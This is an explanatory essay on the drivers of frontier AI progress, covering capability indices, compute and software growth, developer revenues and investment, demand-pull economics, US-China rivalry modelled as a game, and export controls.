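# What drives progress in AI: commercial demand, state rivalry, talent and research tools

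## What AI progress is and what goes into it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do. Since about 2020, most of the attention has gone to large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest that any model has reached at the time. Explaining what drives AI progress means explaining why frontier models improve each year and why they improve by as much as they do. This requires a way to measure improvement and an account of what developers put in to achieve it.

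### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark doesn't track long-run trends well, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years. On a very hard benchmark, a weak model and a much weaker one both score zero. Scores therefore distinguish between models only in the middle range.

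The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the group's way around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

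If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score moves away from 50% as the gap between capability and difficulty grows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming with a shallow slope of 0.08, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and a model with a capability of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

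Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale because some models have been run on more than one of them. Suppose researchers have run model A on an easy and a medium benchmark, and model B on the medium one and a hard one. The medium benchmark shows how far apart A and B are, and that gap links the easy benchmark to the hard one, though no model has been run on both. Across dozens of benchmarks, a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any rise in the index over time is a finding from the scores alone.

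The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in principle a ten-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

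### How fast the frontier has moved

Epoch AI took 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, identified the 17 times the highest score rose, and fitted two straight lines to them. The lines meet at the date that best fits the data, 8 April 2024. The highest score rose by 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). For example, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scores 130, and GPT-5, released less than 14 months after that, scores 150.

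The evidence for the speed-up is fairly solid, but its date is much less certain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the analysts did not test their two lines against a smoothly accelerating curve. A newer analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, divides the models by type instead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have pushed the frontier up by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Newer models have since passed that score.

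It is unclear how general the speed-up is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which was built from WeirdML. The three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. In the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and more computing power went into each answer, so the data cannot show which change mattered most.

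Companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, breaks the index down by developer and finds that the 2024 jump came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. The curve is consistent with two explanations for that later jump. Some observers credit AI agents helping with research, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

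The ECI also has weaknesses. It combines many abilities into one number, which hides differences between models: GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but loses to it in software engineering. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and high-scoring models can still fall short of competent work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and neither met the standard the group expects of its employees. An alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and needs no benchmarks. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all, so it would miss much of what seems to have changed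 in 2024. The ECI is therefore the better of the two measures for long-run comparisons.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Developers can get a better model by using more computing power or by making better use of it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and roughly 10,000-fold in all. Developers increased it by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025.

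Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It includes improvements in both algorithms, such as a new network design, and data, such as a cleaner set of training texts. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute needed for the same result. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites an old example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That is a multiplier of about 33, ignoring the lost capability and the compute needed to train BERT first.

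Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers accumulated since some starting date, so it counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year and software progress is threefold, meaning any given capability takes a third of the operations it took a year earlier. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and fifteen times as many operations as the previous year's model. After two such years, effective compute has grown 225-fold.

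Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. In this example, training compute accounts for about 59% of the growth and software for 41%. The split is sensitive to the software figure, which is uncertain. If software improves sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates from the benchmark data, training compute's share drops to 47%.

Effective compute is a simplification because it assumes that an innovation reduces the compute needed for training by the same factor at every scale. A method might cut the compute for a huge training run tenfold but for a small one only twofold. In that case, part of what looks like progress in methods comes from scaling up.

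### From research effort to software progress

New methods come from research, which has two main inputs, labour and experiment compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labour of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research proper (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Experiment compute is the computing power a developer uses to test ideas, as distinct from training the final model or serving customers. Researchers have to run experiments to develop and check an innovation, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses, so even an algorithm that saves compute takes compute to find.

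A research production function is a formula that says how much software progress a given amount of these inputs yields. The simplest useful one is

$$\text{pace of software progress} = k \times L^{a} \times E^{b}$$

where L is research labour, E is experiment compute, k is a constant, and the exponents a and b say how strongly the pace responds to each input. Take both exponents to be one half, purely for illustration. Doubling the labour and leaving the compute alone multiplies the pace by the square root of two, about 1.41. Doubling the compute alone does the same, and doubling both doubles the pace. A company that wanted to double its pace by hiring alone would need four times the staff. The intuition is a queue: twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas to test, but they share the same chips.

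"Pace" here means the number of doublings in a year. If software progress starts at threefold a year, a pace 1.41 times as fast raises it to about 4.7-fold. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, effective compute would then grow about 24-fold a year instead of 15-fold. In this example, doubling the research staff speeds up software progress a good deal but less than doubles its pace.

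The same formula applies to research tools. A program that lets each researcher do twice the work has the same effect as doubling L, so the pace rises by the same factor of 1.41. A technique that halves the cost of each experiment has the same effect as doubling E.

The formula makes two debatable assumptions. It assumes that extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit, but a team with no spare chips may gain nothing from another hundred colleagues. It also assumes that ideas are equally easy to find at every date, though the easiest discoveries may come first. Outsiders also see little of the labour or compute that goes into AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of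 Anthropic's own figures.

### Demand and supply

The forces that people name as drivers of AI progress fall into two groups. On the demand side, people pay for the research because customers want the product, investors expect a return, or governments fear falling behind. The supply side determines how much progress a given amount of effort produces, which depends on how able the researchers are, what tools they have and how hard the remaining problems are.

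Customers and investors give developers money, which developers spend on chips and staff. The staff design training runs and experiments that run on the chips, and research tools help each person achieve more. This produces better models, which attract more customers. Epoch AI finds that fast-growing revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown. Higher spending also explains most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and that computing per dollar of chips rises about 1.5-fold. Together these imply growth of a little over fivefold a year, close to the observed fivefold, although the figures do not cover exactly the same years.

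The distinction matters because money cannot buy everything at once. If research budgets doubled overnight, the number of people able to do frontier research would stay the same for some time, and part of the new money would go into higher salaries. Conversely, a brilliant research community without money for chips would advance slowly.

This picture leads to five views of what mainly drives AI progress. The first is that customers and investors do, since they pay for the chips and the staff. The second is that rivalry between states does, since it can keep money flowing when commercial returns disappoint. The third is that progress depends mainly on how many capable people universities and companies train. The fourth is that shared code and automated machine learning (AutoML, programs that search for a good model design or training method so that a person doesn't have to) matter most, because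 they make everyone more productive. The fifth is that AI systems are themselves becoming the main driver, as they take over more of the research that produces their successors.

These views can all be partly right, and much of the disagreement about how much weight each deserves depends on three questions. The first is how much of the gain comes from computing power and how much from better methods and data. The larger the share from computing power, the stronger the case that those who pay for it drive progress. The second is whether new ideas are getting harder to find faster than research effort grows. If they are, more talent and better tools may only hold the pace steady, and AI systems that do research would face the same rising difficulty. The third is whether spending, chips and electrical power can keep growing. If they cannot, future progress will depend much more on what researchers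 and their tools can get out of existing computing power.

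## The case that customers and investors drive progress

Frontier models cost so much to build that, on this view, the pace of progress depends on how much customers and investors are willing to pay. Customers buy AI because it does useful work, and investors expect them to buy much more. Their money lets developers add computing power far faster than falling prices alone would allow. Better methods matter too, but companies find them largely because this money funds their research.

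### The loop from customers to chips and back

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 shortly before the company sold shares to the public, shows this process in unusual detail. The company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 the previous September. About 80% of the revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). These customers can spend more the same day a new model can do more of their work, without signing a new contract.

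Much of that revenue pays for developing models that customers cannot buy yet. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. In the last quarter of 2025, the company brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, so investors had to cover the gap. By the second quarter of 2026, it brought in $2.08 for each dollar spent on computing.

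Investors pay for the revenue they expect. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, the latter at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion in total and still holds $131 billion. The capital seems to matter mostly as backing for computing contracts. By Tully's count, Anthropic has signed contracts for about $630 billion of future computing and must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Few suppliers would build data centres on those terms for a company without large reserves.

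Some of the capital comes from suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. As part of the deal, Anthropic committed to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Part of such an investment returns to the investor as sales, so it is weaker evidence of outside confidence than its size suggests.

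Money also determines who gets to use existing chips. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to train its own models. In 2026 Anthropic, whose sales were growing faster than xAI's, agreed to rent the whole site and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

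The last step in the argument is that more chips lead to better models. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If both exponents in the research production function are one half, a fourfold increase in experiment compute with the same staff doubles the pace of software progress. The extra chips also allow larger training runs, though how much of the gain in capability comes from computing power is disputed.

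Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much each round of spending raises revenue. Suppose developers spend a fixed share of their revenue on computing, and a 10% rise in computing improves the models enough to raise revenue by 8%. A one-off boost of 10% then leads to further rises of 8%, 6.4%, 5.1% and so on. Including the original boost, these add up to roughly 50%, and then growth stops. In this example, money multiplies progress that started with something else, perhaps a new method. If a 10% rise in computing raised revenue by more than 10%, growth would continue without outside help, and money could fairly be called the main driver. The sales figures don't show which example is closer to the truth, because methods were improving over the same period.

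### How fast the money has grown

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, whose sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since companies rarely keep paying for something useless.

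Part of the rise in the combined growth rate comes from the faster-growing company, Anthropic, becoming a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose Anthropic starts with a tenth of their combined revenue and grows tenfold a year, while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold. The total then grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up.

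Anthropic's revenue growth sped up at first, with revenue more than doubling from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. That rate is still very fast, at about 4.4-fold a year, but it shows that the eightfold figure for early 2026 is a poor guide to the whole year.

Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, has grown more steadily. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Their later plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026): about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170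 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That would be an 80% rise in a year, slightly above the recent trend of 70% reported by Epoch AI.

These totals overstate what goes into frontier models. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest of it went to other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

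Most of the spending on chips goes to Nvidia. Its revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter. Its net income for the October quarter was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of sales. Buyers are evidently willing to pay far more than the chips cost to make, so a dollar of AI spending buys much less hardware than it would if more companies could supply comparable chips.

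Investors' willingness to fund AI was clearest on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. It had enlarged the offering by about 19% and set the price above its target range, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed the first day 17% higher, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. Some investors were already worried about market volatility and a possible AI bubble. The proceeds would pay for just over four years of Anthropic's research computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026, but the company plans to spend much faster.

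### Why a company can't easily hold back

A company with no rivals might take this money and slow down, because it would already have the customers and each new model would replace one that was still selling well. Competition removes that option if customers can switch to a rival.

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts with no long-term commitment, which let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than its revenue for a single quarter. But most of the payments in its own computing contracts are fixed, and Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. Kahn reports that it has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to multi-year minimum payments, which would make it harder for them to leave.

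Anthropic's slower third quarter may show what happens to a company whose models fall behind. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', with several unpopular releases and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions a seasonal dip in usage and customers' objections to how long Anthropic kept their data from one model. Revenue still rose 45%, so the slowdown is evidence that new business moves quickly to the better model, but it doesn't show that existing customers left in large numbers.

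A company that stops improving its models also risks losing business, because a given level of capability gets cheaper to produce. If software progress is threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the cost of training a model to last year's standard falls by a factor of 4.5. A rival that knew the current methods could then match a $1 billion model a year later for about $220 million, or about $110 million with Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold software progress. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, add to the competition because any company with chips can offer them to customers. Todd thinks that this competition holds prices below what AI is worth to its users, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it may have to cut its prices.

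A developer that wants to charge more than the cost of computing therefore needs a model that others can't yet match, and soon another. This pressure seems to affect even a company that would prefer to go slower. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can automate its research. The incentive it describes is real, although Anthropic has an interest in telling investors that it will keep up.

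Competition could instead slow progress, since price cuts leave less money for research. That had not happened to Anthropic by mid-2026, when its revenue was growing much faster than its computing costs. That could change if revenue growth slows while rivals keep cutting prices.

### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists have long argued about a more general version of this view, called demand-pull, which holds that inventors work on whatever buyers will pay for. The alternative, technology-push, holds that inventions follow from advances in knowledge, which make new things possible whether or not anyone has asked for them. The best-known case for demand-pull is Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966).

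Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, compared about a century of American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices, and found that all three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally turned one to three years later than investment, but they should have turned first if waves of invention had set off the waves of investment. Patent offices took about a year to grant a patent, so the safest reading is that invention and investment moved at about the same time. Schmookler argued that an inventor gains most from an improvement when the industry is already buying equipment.

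Schmookler and several assistants also listed roughly 1,000 important inventions in railroads, farming, paper making and petroleum refining. They found only one or two that a scientific discovery had directly prompted. But most of the records gave no cause, and Schmookler accepted that many of the inventions would have been impossible without earlier science.

Later work also found that investment and patents were linked, but less strongly. In Schmookler's 1966 book, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents for new equipment across up to 23 industries. Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982) repeated the test with patents from 443 large companies, sorted by the industry that would use each invention. Across 245 industries, investment accounted for 54% of the variation. In another version of the calculation, an industry with twice the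 investment had only about 60% more patents, whereas Schmookler had found about twice as many. The link with demand was much weaker for new industrial materials. Scherer concluded that demand matters a great deal, but so does technological opportunity, meaning how much current knowledge allows inventors to do.

Demand and technical opportunity are hard to separate in AI. Models have improved quickly at programming, where much of the demand is, but programming also suits reinforcement learning. So does mathematics, and models have improved quickly there too, even though it earns developers far less money. Technical opportunity therefore probably explains a good part of the progress in programming.

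Timing is a more direct test of the demand-pull view, and at first it counts against that view. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, when no company was earning much from such models. The largest jump in spending came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people could see what it did. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

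The fivefold yearly growth in training compute is a further difficulty, because it began more than two years before ChatGPT launched. A single trend line fitted to the whole period could hide some change in pace, but chatbot revenue can't explain how the growth started.

A defender of the demand-pull view can reply that commercial demand was present earlier in another form. Google's researchers tested the Transformer on machine translation, which Google already offered as a service, and advertising revenue paid their salaries. This accounts for the funding but does little to explain why the design proved so useful for tasks that nobody was paying for at the time.

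A better reply is that demand explains the scale of the later effort even where it doesn't explain the first discovery. Schmookler made the same concession about railroads, where the pattern held only after the pioneer inventions that the industry needed to exist. The reply is persuasive for AI because of the cost of keeping up the trend. With training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $5 million in one year costs about $2.6 billion five years later. A research budget or a patient investor can cover $5 million, but very few organisations could pay $2.6 billion year after year without customers or investors who expect customers to come.

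Reasoning models are an intermediate case. When OpenAI released the first of them in 2024, it already had large revenues and was adding computing power quickly. Money gave OpenAI a strong reason to want a way to build these models, and the staff and chips to look for one. But a workable method still had to exist, and a larger budget could only improve the odds of finding it.

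## The case that rivalry between states drives progress

People who see state rivalry as the main driver think governments are less likely than customers or investors to withdraw their support, because neither the United States nor China will accept a world in which the other has much better AI. On this view, each government will keep providing public money, approving data centres and power plants, and shielding its AI companies from rules that would slow them down, even if the companies' profits disappoint, so a market crash would delay progress but not end it.

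US officials often describe AI as a race with China. Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) opens with clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wants the United States to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Kulacki (2025), a critic of the race idea, writes in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that its American supporters believe the winner will dominate the world, so the United States must win whatever the consequences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a more cautious version of this view. According to Semafor's summary, he argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

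### What the two governments have done

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). This was more than five years before ChatGPT was released, so the Chinese state's ambition can't have been a reaction to the commercial boom that followed.

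Later Chinese policies put more weight on using AI. In 2025 the government launched "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and public services. Chan's testimony to a US congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), also describes a new $138 billion state venture fund, with robotics among its main targets. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome US-led export controls, especially on semiconductors.

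The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, lists more than 90 federal actions. These include cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, selling American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly. Most of the actions involve removing obstacles or setting standards, and few require much new spending.

The Trump administration has mostly kept to this approach in 2026, even after a summer of serious safety failures. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes industry self-regulation the official response to those failures, and that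 Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy.

Fear of what rivals might do with AI can also slow American companies down. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

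### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two governments might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each can either hurry or hold back by limiting how fast its companies develop frontier models. The table scores each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the US score first.

| | China holds back | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

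If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 4 by hurrying. If China hurries, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by hurrying. Hurrying is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore hurry and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to American AI companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone.

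The result depends on how much a government gains by hurrying while the other holds back. Suppose this is worth only 2.5 instead of 4, because the leader might lose control of its own systems or because a short lead brings little lasting advantage. Then a government that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average and hurrying is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. This is an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure enough that the other would too.

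It is hard to tell which game is closer to reality, partly because nobody knows what a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why models should matter so much more than factories, energy, engineers and alliances. People who expect AI to speed up its own development might answer that a small lead could then grow quickly, and they would put the gain close to 4.

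Inspections could make restraint possible even with the original scores. Suppose one side breaks an agreement and the other discovers this early with probability q. If the cheating is discovered, the other side hurries as well and both get 2. If it isn't, the cheater gets 4. The cheater's average score is therefore 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q. This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if q is above one half. Neither side then has to trust the other, but each has to see enough of what happens in the other's data centres to make early discovery more likely than not.

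### Most of the money is private

Governments spend much less on AI than private companies do, which suggests that rivalry between states is not the main source of money for AI. China's whole $138 billion venture fund is about a fifth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone, and only slightly more than Nvidia's net income over two quarters at its recent rate.

Chinese companies don't make up the difference. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI developers, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Chan puts Microsoft's AI spending at about $80 billion in 2025 alone. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who now works at MIT, guesses on the Brookings podcast that the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon exceeds what the Chinese state can currently put into AI.

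These figures leave out what governments do without making large payments. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, Dan Wang notes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Chinese data centres therefore don't have to wait for power, although China built most of that capacity for other uses. The US federal government supports AI mainly through permits and light regulation, which can speed up private investment but can't replace it if investors withdraw.

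It's also unclear how much of US policy is about China. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese politics, while in the United States it is often "a rationalization of policy" that officials wanted for other reasons. The history of chip sales supports this. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. A government determined to maximise its lead would probably not sell its rival better chips for a share of the proceeds, though supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

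It is still unknown whether state rivalry would keep AI funding going through a crash, because private funding has grown throughout the current boom. An older case gives reason for doubt, since rivalry with Japan didn't keep AI going when the technology failed to deliver. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and the US defence research agency DARPA responded with its own programme. DARPA spent about $1 billion over a decade but moved away from its original goals when the results disappointed (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The commercial AI industry shrank in the same years. Governments might be more persistent this time because the stakes seem much higher.

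### How far ahead the United States is

Wang puts the American lead in frontier models at six to nine months and says the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Edelman says the lead could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Wang's estimate amounts to about 7 to 10 points.

Wang's two figures are surprisingly consistent. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress is threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes 8.6 months to grow sevenfold. With sixfold software progress, it takes 6.9 months. A developer with the best current methods and a seventh of the computing power should therefore be about seven to nine months behind. This suggests that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back much more than a shortage of ideas, though the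 check is rough because the sevenfold figure compares whole countries and not individual training runs.

The Chinese companies probably didn't find all those ideas on their own. In the research production function with both exponents at one half, a developer with the same staff as a rival but a seventh of the experiment compute makes software progress at only 38% of the rival's pace. Published research helps fill the gap, and so does distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Chan calls these campaigns serious but says they can't fully explain China's progress, because American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese companies' papers.

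If the United States slowed down, its lead would probably last longer than the usual race argument implies, because that argument assumes China would keep its current pace. At that pace, a six- to nine-month lead would last 12 to 18 months if American developers went at half speed, and six to nine months if they stopped. But Chinese developers would probably slow down too, since they would have fewer new American methods and models to learn from.

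### Export controls: a brake that also encourages thrift

Export controls are the clearest case of one government using AI policy directly against the other. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and tightened the rules a year later. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to get.

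US export controls also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The first controls applied to chips that could exchange data with each other above a certain speed, so Nvidia designed the H800 to stay below that limit while keeping most of the chip's computing speed. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had fast processors with slow connections between them.

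They designed V3's training around that weakness. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, 37 billion of 671 billion, to process each token (a word or part of a word). The engineers limited how many groups of chips each token could be sent to, and arranged the work so that chips could compute while data was in transit. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

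V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in the report, although Meta had used about eleven times as many operations to train its model five months earlier. Ordinary software progress of three- to sixfold a year would explain only a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over those five months. But Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses all its parameters for every token, and Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts models years before the controls. Scarcity therefore contributed less than the elevenfold difference suggests.

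In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with reinforcement learning. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The usual training method needs a second large model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's engineers avoided using a second model by having R1 answer each question several times during training and comparing the answers.

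Chinese developers have continued to work on efficiency. Chan describes new designs from two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, that use less computing and memory on long texts. American companies also work on efficiency, but Chan thinks it is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. Because Chinese companies publish many of their methods, American developers can use them too, and on far more chips. Controls meant to hold back China may therefore slightly speed up progress at the frontier. Nobody can measure this effect well, since American researchers might have found the same methods soon anyway.

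The controls also pushed the Chinese government to build up its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of it in 2025. Chan thinks the controls may speed up China's chip development in the long run, but Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. The Chinese government also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips so that companies buy domestic ones. This adds to the shortage and slows China's AI developers, but the government hopes it will put the country in a stronger position against its rivals later.

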